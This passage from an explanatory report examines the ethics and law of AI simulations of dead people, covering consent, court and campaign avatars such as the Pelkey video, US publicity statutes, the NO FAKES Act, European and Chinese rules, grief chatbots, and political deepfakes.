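A rule of presumed consent would treat people as willing unless they had objected. Since 2020 England has taken this approach to organ donation for most adults, although medical staff still consult the family. A fair version for personas would need good evidence that most people would agree to the particular use, whether a private chatbot or a television appearance. People would also have to know about the rule while alive and have an easy way to refuse. Nobody who died before the rule existed could have refused under it, so the rule could not justify simulating them.

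Critics object that silence about personas usually means the question never came up. In the invented story, Laura died before these services were well known. Spitale and Germani add that a person might be happy for relatives to read their diary without wanting an AI to generate new statements from it. As with predictions of medical choices, a rule that suits most people would be wrong about the rest, who may care the most.

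Organ donation can save a patient's life, a justification that personas lack. Cécile Fabre, whom Scarre discusses, argues that a sick person's need for an organ can override the dead person's refusal. Scarre answers that the refusal expresses the autonomy of someone who was alive when they made it, so it deserves weight against the patient's claim. Another difference is that donors can foresee the purpose their organs will serve, while a persona can keep saying new things for years.

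A rule against simulating people who never said whether they wanted it also has a drawback, because some of them would have loved the idea. Their families would lose a chatbot but keep the letters, photographs and recordings. That loss seems smaller than the wrong done to someone who would have refused, at least if the persona is to appear in public.

### Five hard examples

**Consent to a private chatbot does not cover a broadcast.** Suppose Daniel helps to build a chatbot of himself for his two daughters. After he dies, a documentary maker wants to put it on television, and the daughters are willing. They can agree for themselves, as far as their own feelings and their side of the messages are concerned, but they cannot extend what Daniel agreed to. Viewers also could not correct the chatbot's mistakes, as his daughters could. The daughters could instead go on television and talk about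 him themselves. Joaquin Oliver's parents also moved a simulation from private use to television, but their son had agreed to neither, so their defence has to rest on what they know of him and on their right to campaign.

If a sister wants a private chatbot of their mother and her brother finds the idea horrible, she can reasonably build it from her own correspondence, as long as the chatbot never contacts him and she keeps his messages out of it. If she wants to show it at the funeral, he should be able to stop her, because the family can still make a persona next year if he changes his mind, but he can't undo having seen one. This gives even a spiteful brother a veto, but the sister could still read their mother's letters aloud.

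**The person was a public figure.** OpenAI's 2023 usage policy, as Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska describe it, required a simulation of a real person to have that person's explicit consent or a clear label, but exempted historical public figures. The exemption is partly reasonable, because public figures can expect to be quoted, criticized and parodied, and a large public record makes false statements easier to catch. But someone who chose a public life did not agree to let strangers speak as them. Qiao's fans could have shared his songs and interviews without making him appear to say anything new. An obvious parody is acceptable because nobody takes the words as the person's own.

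The composer Antonio Salieri died in 1825, and Peter Shaffer's play *Amadeus* made him Mozart's jealous murderer. Scarre argues that time does not weaken a dead person's claims, because they belong to someone who was once as alive as we are. He rejects a fictional archaeologist's view that a man's title to his grave goods lapses after a couple of thousand years. The person's concern may lapse, though, since few people mind what strangers will think of them centuries later. Salieri did mind being accused of murdering Mozart, and he denied the rumour to the pianist Ignaz Moscheles near the end of his life. A chatbot that had him confess would therefore go against an interest he seems to have had, while one that invented his favourite food would not. Nobody alive can give permission on his behalf, so the maker's duties are to stay close to the sources and make clear which words are invented.

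Suppose the lawyers for Pelkey's killer, Horcasitas, had made their own avatar of Pelkey to ask the judge for a short sentence. They could have pointed to the same forgiving character and the same writings as his sister did. Many people would find this grotesque, but Pelkey agreed to neither avatar, so it is hard to say why the lawyers' version would wrong him if his sister's did not. A rule that relied on the family's permission would let only one side of a contested hearing speak as the dead man. The defence has a serious interest in its client's liberty, but it can pursue that interest with real evidence, such as the text messages from Pelkey's phone that led to the second trial.

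Family permission works even worse when the killer is the next of kin. A man who kills his wife would ordinarily be among the first people asked to speak for her. Most US states already stop killers from inheriting from their victims, and a rule based on family permission would need a similar exclusion. That exclusion could reasonably extend to anyone who wants the persona to influence the case, including relatives who hope for a longer sentence.

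## What the law lets people do with a dead person's face and voice

American law already comes close to requiring the family's permission to use a dead person's face or voice, but mainly when the face or voice has commercial value. In many states, rights over a likeness pass to heirs, much as a house or a copyright does. Words invented for a simulation fall under defamation and privacy law instead, where claims traditionally end when the person dies.

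### Claims that end at death

In the early 1890s a women's association planned to show a statue of the late Mary Hamilton Schuyler, a New York philanthropist, alongside one of the suffragist Susan B. Anthony at the Chicago world's fair. Schuyler's nephew sued to stop it, partly because she had not sympathised with the campaign for women's rights. In *Schuyler v. Curtis* (1895) New York's highest court ruled against him, because any right of privacy she had "expired at the same time" as she did. Relatives could make the same complaint today about an avatar that promotes a cause the dead person disliked.

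Lawyers have repeated this rule for nearly 130 years, but *Postmortem Privacy*, a 2024 article in the Michigan Law Review, documents exceptions that courts began making early on. In 1912 Kentucky's highest court held that a photographer had violated the privacy of the parents of dead conjoined twins by taking extra pictures and sending one to the Copyright Office. In 2010 a California appeal court let parents sue the highway patrol for circulating photographs of their daughter's body after a car crash. The widow of the basketball player Kobe Bryant recovered about $30 million over pictures from the site of the helicopter crash that killed him and their daughter. In these cases the injured party was the living family. Not all courts agree, and in 1951 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a claim much like the California one because the parents were not in the picture.

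Courts have been far less willing to let relatives sue over written accounts of a death than over photographs of the corpse. A simulated persona differs from both because it shows the dead person apparently alive and well. Relatives would have to convince a court that this can hurt them as much as a photograph of the corpse. In Arkansas, they could instead sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which the state's supreme court let a family do after rejecting their privacy claim. That claim requires outrageous behaviour, so it would rarely succeed against someone who meant the persona as a tribute.

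False light, which concerns publicity that gives a misleading picture of someone, is the American privacy claim that best fits invented words. *Postmortem Privacy* finds the old rule firmly in place only for this privacy claim. The daughters of a sea captain who died in a storm sued over his portrayal in the film *The Perfect Storm*. A federal appeals court left open the possibility that close relatives could sue over an egregious attack on a dead person's memory, but held that the film was not such an attack. Defamation law is just as restrictive. Bartholomew (2024), in *A Right to Be Left Dead*, notes an unusual exception in Rhode Island, which allows suits over defamatory obituaries published within three months of the death.

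In the United States, if an avatar of a dead man confesses to a crime he did not commit, his family will usually have no legal claim over the false confession, though they may have one over the use of his face.

### A face as inherited property

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice. Two events in the summer of 1977 helped make it inheritable. The US Supreme Court, in a case about a television station that had broadcast a human cannonball's entire act, compared the right to patents and copyrights, which pass to heirs. Elvis Presley's death that summer also began a long fight over who could profit from his identity. Many states have since created a post-mortem right, lasting anywhere from ten years to forever.

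California's version, section 3344.1 of its Civil Code, protects a "deceased personality", meaning anyone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died. In *Reconciling California's Pre, Post, and Per Mortem Rights of Publicity*, Fennimore explains that legislators added the second condition in 2010 after a seller put the names of soldiers killed in Iraq on anti-war T-shirts. A murder victim could also qualify if publicity about the killing gave his face commercial value.

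Until 2025, California's law did little about films because it exempted creative works. Since January of that year, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) has made anyone who uses a digital replica of a deceased personality in a film or sound recording without permission liable for at least $10,000. A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-generated version of a person's voice or appearance, in something the person did not perform or in a materially altered performance. But another clause still limits liability under the section to products, services and advertising, so a studio could argue that the new rule on films has no effect. A court would probably resist a reading that made the amendment pointless.

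In California, heirs cannot recover damages for any use that happens before they register their claim with the state. If the person left no instructions, the right goes to the surviving spouse, children, grandchildren or parents. If there are none, the right ends, even if the person has a surviving sibling. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, a federal appeals court has limited the law to people who were domiciled in California when they died.

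New York created its post-mortem right in 2020, in section 50-f of its Civil Rights Law. The right covers only people who died on or after 29 May 2021 and lasts for 40 years, according to Ochoa's *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*. The law originally let filmmakers use a digital replica of a dead performer without permission if the credits and advertisements carried a conspicuous disclaimer. An amendment in force since 11 December 2025 removed this defence, according to MSK's *New York State Legislature's Preliminary Response to AI* (2025), a law firm alert. A plaintiff no longer has to show that anyone was likely to be deceived.

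The experiments on deepfake warnings partly support the change, because many viewers relied on a video even after a warning. But the amendment also lets heirs stop replicas that confuse nobody, and it narrows the exemption for documentaries and biographical works. The exemption used to apply "regardless of the degree of fictionalization", whereas New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) allows "some degree", which could lead to disputes over how much is too much.

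Tennessee has the broadest state law, the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security), which has been in force since July 2024 and protects everyone, famous or not. It covers simulated voices as well as recorded ones, and applies to anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public, even if they sell nothing. Heirs hold the right for ten years, and then for as long as they keep using it commercially. Louisiana's narrower 2022 law concerns commercial use.

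| Law | Who has protection | Term after death | Uses it covers | Main exemptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 3344.1 | People with commercial value at death or because of it | 70 years | Products and advertising; digital replicas in films and recordings | News, comment, satire, biography that does not pose as an authentic recording | Actual damages, with a minimum of $750 for products and $10,000 for replicas |
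| New York, section 50-f | Performers and people with commercial value who died from 29 May 2021 | 40 years | Products and advertising; replicas of performers in films, recordings and live music | News, political works, satire, biography | Actual damages or $2,000, whichever is more, plus profits |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Everyone | 10 years, then while heirs keep using it | Advertising and fundraising; making a voice or likeness public | News, comment, satire and self-portrayal, as far as free speech protects them | Injunction, damages, profits |
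| Louisiana, 2022 law | Individuals | 50 years | Commercial use, including digital replicas | News, commentary, satire | Damages |
| NO FAKES Act (not yet law) | Everyone | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | Making a replica public; tools designed to make one | News, comment, satire, biography, non-profit schools and libraries | Civil suit; removal from platforms |

California, New York and the federal bill define a digital replica by its voice or appearance, so a chatbot that only produces text is not one, however closely it imitates the dead person's writing. Kuyda's Roman bot and the Anne Frank chatbot would both be excluded. An heir could still bring a claim against a company for using a famous dead person's name to sell a chatbot, but the claim would be about advertising. It would be no stronger if the chatbot misrepresented what the person believed.

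Copyright also gives heirs a little control. The writer of a letter or text message normally owns its copyright, which passes to heirs and usually lasts for 70 years after the writer's death. Heirs could use it against a persona that recites long passages, but copyright does not protect a person's style or the sound of their voice.

### The NO FAKES Act

The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would create the first federal right over digital replicas. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, although some senators were worried about free speech (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*). The House committee had not yet taken up its version. Congress had still not passed the bill on 21 November, when Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, urged it to do so in a New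 York Times essay (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the right belongs to every human being, "living or dead", whether or not they made money from their likeness. Heirs hold it for ten years. They can then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show that they made or authorised public use of the voice or likeness during the preceding two years. The committee added that having a recording or film on sale in which the person is readily identifiable counts as public use.

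This renewal rule suits the estates of singers and actors. But suppose a plumber's widow wants nobody ever to simulate him and turns down every request. She will lose her veto after ten years because she never allowed any use, though she could have kept it by licensing his face for an advertisement. The rule makes sense for a right meant to earn money, since it releases faces that nobody is selling, but it defeats the purpose of a right meant to let families refuse.

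The bill also lets heirs override the dead person. A licence must be in writing and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, which is good protection against vague permissions. But after the death the heirs sign the licence, and nothing obliges them to follow the person's wishes. Daniel agreed only to a private chatbot for his two daughters, but they could lawfully license a television version.

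If someone died at least ten years before the bill becomes law, their heirs would have to register soon after it takes effect and show recent authorised use to control digital replicas of that person. The Agatha Christie writing course could count as such a use, and her family might then have that control in the United States until 2046.

The federal bill would preserve state laws only if they were in force on 2 January 2025. It would therefore preserve California's rule on films, which took effect one day earlier. New York removed the disclaimer defence eleven months after the cutoff, so Congress might undo that change, perhaps unintentionally.

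### Europe and China

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which governs how organisations use personal data, does not apply to dead people's data, but its preamble lets member states make their own rules for it. Living people keep their rights under the regulation. Bianca, whose grandmother became a chatbot in Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's story, could therefore object to a company's use of her own messages, even in a country where nobody could object on her grandmother's behalf.

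National rules on dead people's data differ. Denmark applies data protection law for ten years after a death. France lets people leave directions on whether companies should keep, delete or pass on their data. In Spain, relatives and heirs can ask for access or deletion unless the person forbade it. Such rules apply to a company that stores a dead person's messages, but not to a son who uses copies of them on his own phone for a private project, because purely personal use is exempt.

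In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending the Copyright Act to let people object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face, voice or body. The protection would last for 50 years after death, and the government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026. Unlike California's law, it would apply whether or not the person's identity was worth money.

Article 994 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue anyone who harms the person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. Other close relatives, including siblings, may sue if none of these is alive. The Code also forbids using technology to forge somebody's likeness, and it extends the rules on likeness to voices. Qiao Renliang's parents could have invoked this law against the fans who simulated him. The cheap Chinese services for mourners are fairly safe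 from such lawsuits, since their customers are usually the people who would have the right to sue.

China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, require services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to notify the person concerned and get their separate consent. The rules do not specify how this works if the person has died. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have barred companion services from simulating an elderly user's relatives. This would have ruled out a chatbot of an elderly widow's late husband, even if both of them had wanted it.

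| Law | Who has protection | Term after death | Uses it covers | Main exemptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, data directions | Everyone who leaves them | No fixed term | Storage, deletion and disclosure of data | Private use | Companies must carry them out |
| Denmark, data law | Everyone | 10 years | Organisations' use of personal data | Private use, journalism | Deletion, fines, compensation |
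| Denmark, 2025 proposal | Everyone | 50 years | Publishing realistic digital imitations | Satire, parody, social criticism | Removal, compensation |
| China, Civil Code | Everyone | While close relatives survive | Harm to name, likeness, reputation, privacy or voice | News, teaching and some public-interest uses | Ending the use, apology, damages |

### What the reformers would change

*Postmortem Privacy* and *A Right to Be Left Dead* both argue that current American law is badly designed, but they propose nearly opposite changes.

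*Postmortem Privacy* bases the right on the interests of the living and leaves aside whether the dead themselves have a claim. People care now about how others will treat them after death, relatives care about the person they lost, and society has an interest in treating the dead with respect. On this view, the right should belong to everyone, not only to people with commercial value. Its main purpose should be to let people and their survivors limit the commercial use of a dead person's identity. The article objects that the current system encourages unrelated companies to buy up portfolios of rights to dead celebrities.

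Bartholomew wants a much narrower right. He sorts the possible reasons for such a right into dignity, consumer protection and property. Dignity claims mostly end at death and weaken further with time. Consumers are less likely to rely on a dead person's endorsement, although a good replica might fool people who don't know the person is dead. That leaves property law, which already has rules about what survives its owner. His right would depend on the person's directions in a will, last for a limited time, and apply only if the person had used their identity commercially while alive. He criticises the New York and Louisiana laws for applying the same tests and defences to the living and the dead.

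They disagree most about people like Christopher Pelkey, who never sold his likeness. Bartholomew's requirement of prior exploitation would leave such people without a right, so a stranger could simulate them and the family would have no claim under this part of the law. This limits the law's reach and protects speech. But someone who never sold their image is hardly more likely than an actor to welcome a simulation, and may well be less likely. Prior exploitation is a reasonable test if the right is meant to protect money, but a poor one if the right is meant to control how others use a person's identity, as *Postmortem Privacy* argues.

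In *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025), the law professor Victoria Haneman proposes giving a dead person's estate a time-limited right to have the person's data deleted. An executor could instruct a company to erase the messages, recordings and photographs it holds before anyone trains a model on them. The estate would gain no power over films, plays or biographies, so the proposal raises fewer problems for free speech than a right over replicas would. Once the time limit passed, companies and historians would know that the estate could no longer have the data deleted.

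But an executor who deletes the data in time may destroy the only copy of messages that another relative would have treasured or a historian would have wanted in fifty years. An executor who is too upset to deal with it may miss the deadline. Deletion also covers only the data that companies hold. Erasing every account Pelkey had would not have prevented the avatar, because makers need so little material that a family will nearly always have enough of its own.

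### "Do not simulate me"

People can write a clause in their will that forbids any simulation of them. A will mainly disposes of property, so the clause's legal force depends on whether they own a right it can apply to. A famous Californian can leave their right of publicity to a trustee with instructions not to license it. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, did something similar when he left his rights to a charitable foundation and restricted their use for 25 years. In California, an electrician whose face has no commercial value owns no such right, so nobody would have to follow the same clause in the electrician's will.

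The NO FAKES Act would help the electrician, because he would own the right and could leave it to a friend he trusted to refuse. If he wrote only "nobody may simulate me" and the right then passed to his children, they could probably license a persona anyway. He also could not make the refusal last beyond ten years without allowing the use he objected to. Legislators could fix both problems by making a written refusal binding on heirs for a fixed term, with no need to renew it.

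Most US states have also adopted a uniform law on digital assets that lets people decide whether an online company may disclose their messages to an executor. They can state their choice in a will or through a tool the company provides, which takes priority over the will. Refusing disclosure can keep the messages from the family, but not from the friends who received them.

A refusal, like a permission, is more useful if it is specific. The will should state which uses it forbids, who may enforce it and what should happen to the accounts. The person should also tell their family in advance, since relatives might not open the will until after the funeral, and a persona can be ready within days.

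### Objections from free speech and history

In *Tell Congress*, written for the digital rights group EFF, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the NO FAKES Act would add another layer of internet censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms of AI replicas. The worry is about the bill's takedown process. A platform that receives a valid notice must remove the replica, and large services that host users' uploads must also remove matching copies. The person who posted it can object, and the platform restores it if nobody sues within 14 days, which is a long time for satire about a current event. Someone who knowingly files a false objection risks a $25,000 penalty. Honest mistakes would not be penalized, but an amateur historian who is unsure of the law may still decide not to object.

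The person who can block a biographer's work is often the one with the most to hide. An estate could license a flattering digital portrait and threaten anyone who makes a critical one. Courts have recognized this risk. In 2018, a California appeal court dismissed the actress Olivia de Havilland's lawsuit over her portrayal in a television drama, observing that a person portrayed in such a work "does not own history". De Havilland was alive and could speak for herself, so an heir's claim to control the story ought to be weaker still.

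Stronger protection for the dead has restricted speech in some countries. German law gives a person's dignity some protection after death, though this protection fades over time. The adopted son of Gustaf Gründgens, an actor whose career had flourished under the Nazis, used it to stop publication of Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, whose main character closely resembled Gründgens. The Federal Constitutional Court let the ban stand in 1971. China makes it a crime to insult "heroes and martyrs", and in 2021 a court sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months in prison for comments that questioned the official account of soldiers' deaths on the Indian border.

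Neither case involved a replica, and a law against forged recordings need not threaten novels or blogs. California and the NO FAKES Act both exempt documentary and biographical portrayals, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person took part in an authentic recording. This sensibly lets a historian invent a speech for a simulated Churchill if viewers know it is a simulation, but not pass it off as newly found footage.

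A documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain, who died in 2018, shows how the federal bill's exemption might work. The filmmakers used a synthetic copy of his voice for some lines and did not tell the audience. Viewers who thought these were archive recordings had the false impression that the exemption excludes, so the film would probably have needed permission under the bill. A caption would probably have been enough to avoid this. New York's law would not apply, because Bourdain died too early. The bill sets no threshold for how many viewers must be fooled, which matters because some people will miss or discount any caption.

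The exemption protects viewers from mistaking a replica for a recording, but it doesn't require the replica's words to be fair to the person. A clearly labelled replica of Salieri could confess to murdering Mozart and still be exempt. That is probably right for a legal rule, since otherwise judges would have to decide what Salieri really thought.

### The Pelkey video under each law

Hardly any of these laws would have stopped the avatar shown at the Arizona sentencing, though it is just what people imagine they are meant to prevent. Arizona's courts recognise a right of publicity that survives death, as the state's Court of Appeals confirmed in *In re Estate of Reynolds* (2014), but it concerns the use of someone's identity for trade, and Wales was not selling anything. Louisiana's law does not cover the video either, for the same reason.

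California's law would apply only if Pelkey had been domiciled there and his likeness had commercial value. Even then, the family could rely on the biographical exemption, because the video represented him as himself and opened with a statement that AI had made it. New York's rule on replicas protects professional performers, and Pelkey was not one.

Tennessee's law and the NO FAKES Act can apply even if nothing is sold and the dead person wasn't famous. Posting the video on YouTube clearly makes it available to the public, and playing it in an open courtroom may too. But both laws let the heirs give permission, and Pelkey's relatives made the video themselves. At most, they might have needed permission from a different relative. If Pelkey had died without a will, a spouse or children, Arizona's inheritance rules would put his parents ahead of his sister, so Wales would have needed their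 agreement. His parents would also have had the first claim in China, but only if the video harmed him.

Data protection law would not have helped either, since the EU's regulation excludes the dead and the family used its own pictures. Haneman's right would not have covered those pictures. Pelkey's sister might have felt some moral obligation to follow a clause in his will, but he died at 37 in a sudden confrontation, and few people that age have a will.

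Horcasitas had the strongest practical reason to object, but he could not have used any of these laws, because none gives a claim to the person a replica addresses. His remedy came from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The federal bill could make such a hearing more lopsided. Under the bill, if his lawyers had made their own avatar of Pelkey asking for a short sentence, the family could have claimed that it was unauthorised, and the lawyers, unlike the family, would have had to argue that their avatar counted as biography or comment.

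## Memorials, campaigns and political messages

Most simulations of dead people are never used in court. Some are used by only one mourner, while others reach lawmakers, social media users or voters who never met the dead person. Usually, their makers want to comfort mourners but seek attention or votes from wider audiences.

### Personas for one mourner or one family

Michael Bommer, a German with terminal cancer, helped to make an AI persona of himself. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes how he answered questions about his life and opinions and recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could copy his voice. The persona uses language models to reply to new questions, so his wife might hear his voice give an opinion he never held. According to a German press report, the persona was to belong to her and she could delete it. In the invented story of Henry, by contrast,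 the company running his chatbot refused to shut it down for his children. Bommer welcomed the project, but his wife was unsure whether she would ever use the persona.

Jessica Pereira had no part in making the chatbot that imitated her. She died of a rare liver disease in 2012, aged 23, and her fiancé, Joshua Barbeau, later made it with Project December, a service for building chatbots. He supplied some of her old texts and Facebook messages and a short description, and the model wrote new messages in her style. No public record shows that she would have agreed. Barbeau knew he was talking to a chatbot, but Hatherley and colleagues quote him as saying that "your emotions are not an intellectual thing."

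James Vlahos recorded about twelve hours of interviews with his dying father and built a "Dadbot", which used an older, clumsier design that matched a user's words to stories, jokes and recordings. It was easier to check because users could often tell when it had nothing suitable. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that a less fluent persona may sometimes be more accountable for this reason.

In private, a simulation of a dead person mostly offers affection, advice or reassurance in that person's name. But Christi Angel's simulation of her late partner, Cameroun, told her that he was "in hell". As a practising Christian, she found this very distressing, and knowing him well did not help her judge whether it was true.

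### Sixteen mourners and two chatbots

The volunteers in Manning and colleagues' study were 22 to 50 years old, and the people they had lost had died from a few months to more than twenty years earlier. Each volunteer joined a Zoom session of about an hour and spent about 20 minutes with a chatbot that spoke as the dead person and another 20 with one that described that person, in random order. The researchers then interviewed the volunteers about the difference. A researcher relayed the messages by hand, so each answer took 60 to 90 seconds.

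Even at that speed, the first-person version affected people strongly. One volunteer said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad." Another thanked the chatbot for keeping her grandmother's promise to visit her after death. A third preferred the version that described her mother, because the first-person one was "almost too real." The descriptive version bothered one man, who disliked hearing a stranger introduce itself as his grandfather's representative.

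Some of the most moving lines were also the least specific. A chatbot playing a family friend asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" The volunteer wondered how it had come up with that. But the question would suit almost anybody who looks after other people, so it is poor evidence that the model had captured what the friend was like. This hardly matters if the aim is comfort, but it matters more when volunteers ask about things they never knew, as many did, because they can't check the answer any better than a stranger could.

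Several volunteers worried about becoming dependent on the chatbots, though they usually worried more that other people would. One feared that her brother, who was still struggling with the death, might "get addicted to trying to figure it out." The study cannot show whether she was right, because each person used the chatbots only once and the researchers recruited only people who were willing to talk to an AI version of someone they had lost.

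### The proposal to use personas in therapy

Grief therapists use an exercise called the empty chair, in which the patient speaks to the dead person as if they were in the room, then answers from that person's point of view. Hatherley and colleagues propose that an AI persona could give the answers instead. A patient might start with a letter, move on to the empty chair and then the persona, and gradually talk to the persona less. Making the persona might also help, much as drawing the person does in art therapy, because the patient has to decide what to remember and how.

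Hatherley and colleagues reply to five objections:

- **Personas could interfere with healthy grieving.** Doctors already give grieving people antidepressants, so the useful question is whether a treatment works.
- **Personas could deceive patients.** An imagined conversation has to feel real to help, and therapists can exclude patients who are prone to delusions.
- **Companies could profit from addiction.** Drug companies have the same incentive, and the usual response is to regulate them.
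- **Simulating people without consent could violate their dignity or privacy.** Actors take liberties with dead people too, and this performance would be private and supervised.
- **A live deepfake could do the job more safely**, with the therapist wearing the dead person's face and choosing the words. The patient would then have no part in creating the portrayal, and the therapist would not know how the person wrote.

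The comparison with medicine is the weakest of these replies, because regulators require trials of drugs and nobody has run one on personas. Hatherley and colleagues accept this, saying that current personas are not ready for clinical use and calling for research.

Researchers have found that the empty chair exercise eases complicated grief, but in that exercise the patient supplies both sides of the conversation. An AI persona replaces one side with a model's output, which could include a claim that the dead person is "in hell". A therapist speaking through a deepfake would not say that by accident, so the deepfake seems safer to test first.

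Therapy may also require a persona to be inaccurate. If a patient is trying to forgive an abusive father, the therapist may want to leave out his hostile language. The patient knows what the father was like, so a politer version doesn't mislead them, but a judge or congregation hearing it would get a false picture of him.

### Parents who campaign

Joaquin Oliver, one of the 17 people killed in the Parkland school shooting, would have turned 25 on 4 August 2025. That day, Jim Acosta, formerly of CNN, released a five-minute conversation with an AI persona that Oliver's parents had made from things he had written, said and posted online. According to Semafor, the conversation covered basketball, Star Wars and gun violence. The persona recommended "a mix of stronger gun control laws, mental health support, and community engagement." It also said, "Though my life was cut short, I want to keep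 inspiring others."

The parents could support the first statement with anything their son wrote about guns, but nothing he wrote could support the second, which describes his feelings about his own death. Even the policy answer sounds more like a reasonable position generated by a language model than like something a 17-year-old would say. That fits the finding that digital twins give flatter and more socially acceptable answers than the people they imitate.

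The video drew fierce criticism, although it had only about 22,000 views when The Star's *Backlash after 'interview' with AI avatar of US school shooting victim* (2025) appeared. TheWrap's *Jim Acosta's Interview With AI Parkland Shooting Victim Torched* (2025) quotes a Bluesky user who called the video a "grotesque puppet show" that used the parents' heartbreak. The Spectator Australia's *Jim Acosta's AI interview is a Black Mirror monster* (2025) called it "ghoulish."

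Mediaite's *Dad Hits Back At Critics Slamming Jim Acosta Talk With AI Model* transcribes a video in which Manuel Oliver, Joaquin's father, answered the critics. He said that the interview was his and his wife's idea and that "Joaquin has a lot of things to say." He said that anyone who objected to the AI had "the wrong problem", because the real problem was that somebody had shot his son. He had told Acosta that he was not trying to bring Joaquin back to life, but in the video he said that "thanks to AI, we can bring him back." Barbeau also held both thoughts at once, as people in grief often do.

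The charge that Acosta exploited the parents is weak, since they approached him. The puppet comparison is fairer, because people watch an interview to learn what somebody thinks, and Acosta's questions could only show what the model would generate. Acosta did make it plain who was behind the persona by interviewing the father, Manuel Oliver, on the same programme. But Oliver could have made the case for gun control himself, and an opponent could have argued with him. It is much harder to contradict a murdered teenager, even when his parents or a model wrote the argument.

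The Olivers had already used their son's voice to lobby Congress. On 14 February 2024, six years after the shooting, their organisation Change the Ref and the student-led group March for Our Lives launched the Shotline. Visitors to its website could choose one of six people killed with guns and send a call in that person's synthetic voice to their representative in Congress. The six included Uziyah Garcia, a ten-year-old killed at his school in Uvalde, Texas. Joaquin's message stated that his parents had used AI to recreate his voice.

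That explanation was better than the announcement at the start of the Pelkey video because it named the people responsible. The calls also claimed little about what the victims believed. Nobody supposes that a ten-year-old left a position on gun legislation, so a listener could reasonably treat the call as a petition from his family. But the office staff had never heard Uziyah speak, and any child's voice would probably have affected them the same way. The likeness was his family's reason for using this voice, but it mattered to the staff only because the call told them that this was a particular dead boy.

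### Strangers with a video generator

In March 2024, synthetic videos of several dead Chinese celebrities spread on short-video platforms. One showed Qiao Renliang greeting his fans, and its makers did not know him or his family. According to Shi and DiFranzo, his father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed. Later reports said it had come down, but its removal from every platform could not be confirmed. Shi and DiFranzo also cite a *Legal Daily* investigation that linked such videos to a wider trade, including paid courses in how to make them.

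The video showed Qiao greeting his fans as if he were still there, without giving him opinions he might not have held. Fans could judge how well it matched his performances, but they had not known him personally, as his grieving parents had. His parents also had no practical way to avoid the video, because a platform can put it in anyone's feed.

OpenAI's video app Sora let far more people do this. When it launched at the end of September 2025, living users could control whether other people put them in videos, but the dead had no such protection. Within three weeks, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025), users had made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing from the police and saying crude or racist things. Others made videos of Robin Williams, who had restricted the use of his image,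 and sent them to his daughter Zelda. She asked them to stop and wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want."

These clips are objectionable because they used King's face to repeat racist stereotypes he spent his life opposing, while his children were alive to see it. Hardly anyone can have believed that King robbed a shop, so the Arizona appeal judges' objection, that a viewer may take invented words for the dead man's own, doesn't apply to most of the clips. Some mockery of public figures deserves protection because it makes a point about them, but a clip of King stealing groceries makes no point about him.

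Fortune (2025) reports that Bernice King called the use of her father Martin Luther King Jr.'s image "demeaning, disjointed". On 16 October, OpenAI and his estate announced that the company had paused Sora videos depicting him. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately have control. The changed rule, quoted by CP24 (2025), allowed an estate or authorised representative to ask OpenAI to keep a person's likeness out of Sora.

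Under the rule, the family had to find the videos and then complain, which is easier for a well-organised estate than for the relatives of somebody briefly famous. The rule is also blunt, since a block on King stops a history teacher's careful reconstruction along with the racist jokes. Still, it gave the King family a way to block videos of him, which they had not had when the app launched. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) notes that the company cracked down only after estates and an actors' union protested.

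The rule did not last long, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April, and the company set 24 September as the end date for developers' access, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) links the closure to the computing power Sora consumed, and the company said the research team would turn to simulation for robotics. The closure therefore did not settle how video generators should treat dead people's likenesses, and the makers of other generators can set their own rules.

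### Dead leaders on the campaign trail

Political parties want something definite from the dead, which is an endorsement. These are the best-documented cases since 2024, all from India except Suharto's.

| Leader | Year of death | Who released the persona | What it said in the leader's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| M. Karunanidhi | 2018 | DMK, his party | His son is governing the state of Tamil Nadu well |
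| J. Jayalalithaa | 2016 | AIADMK, her party | The state government is "corrupt and useless" |
| H. Vasanthakumar | 2020 | Unclear; it appeared on Instagram | Support for his son, days before voting began |
| Suharto | 2008 | A deputy chairman of Golkar, his party in Indonesia | Vote for Golkar's candidates |
| C. N. Annadurai | 1969 | TVK, a rival of the DMK, which he founded | The DMK has betrayed his principles; support TVK's leader |

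Al Jazeera's *How AI is resurrecting dead Indian politicians as election looms* (2024) describes how the Karunanidhi persona was made. Local party members supplied the script, party staff vetted it, and the firm Muonium recreated his face as it looked in the 1990s. In January 2024 the persona appeared on a screen at a friend's book launch and spoke for eight minutes. It praised Karunanidhi's son, M. K. Stalin, then the state's chief minister, for his conduct during the Covid pandemic. It said the nation knew how Stalin had fought to save lives, "and so do I," although Karunanidhi had died before the pandemic began.

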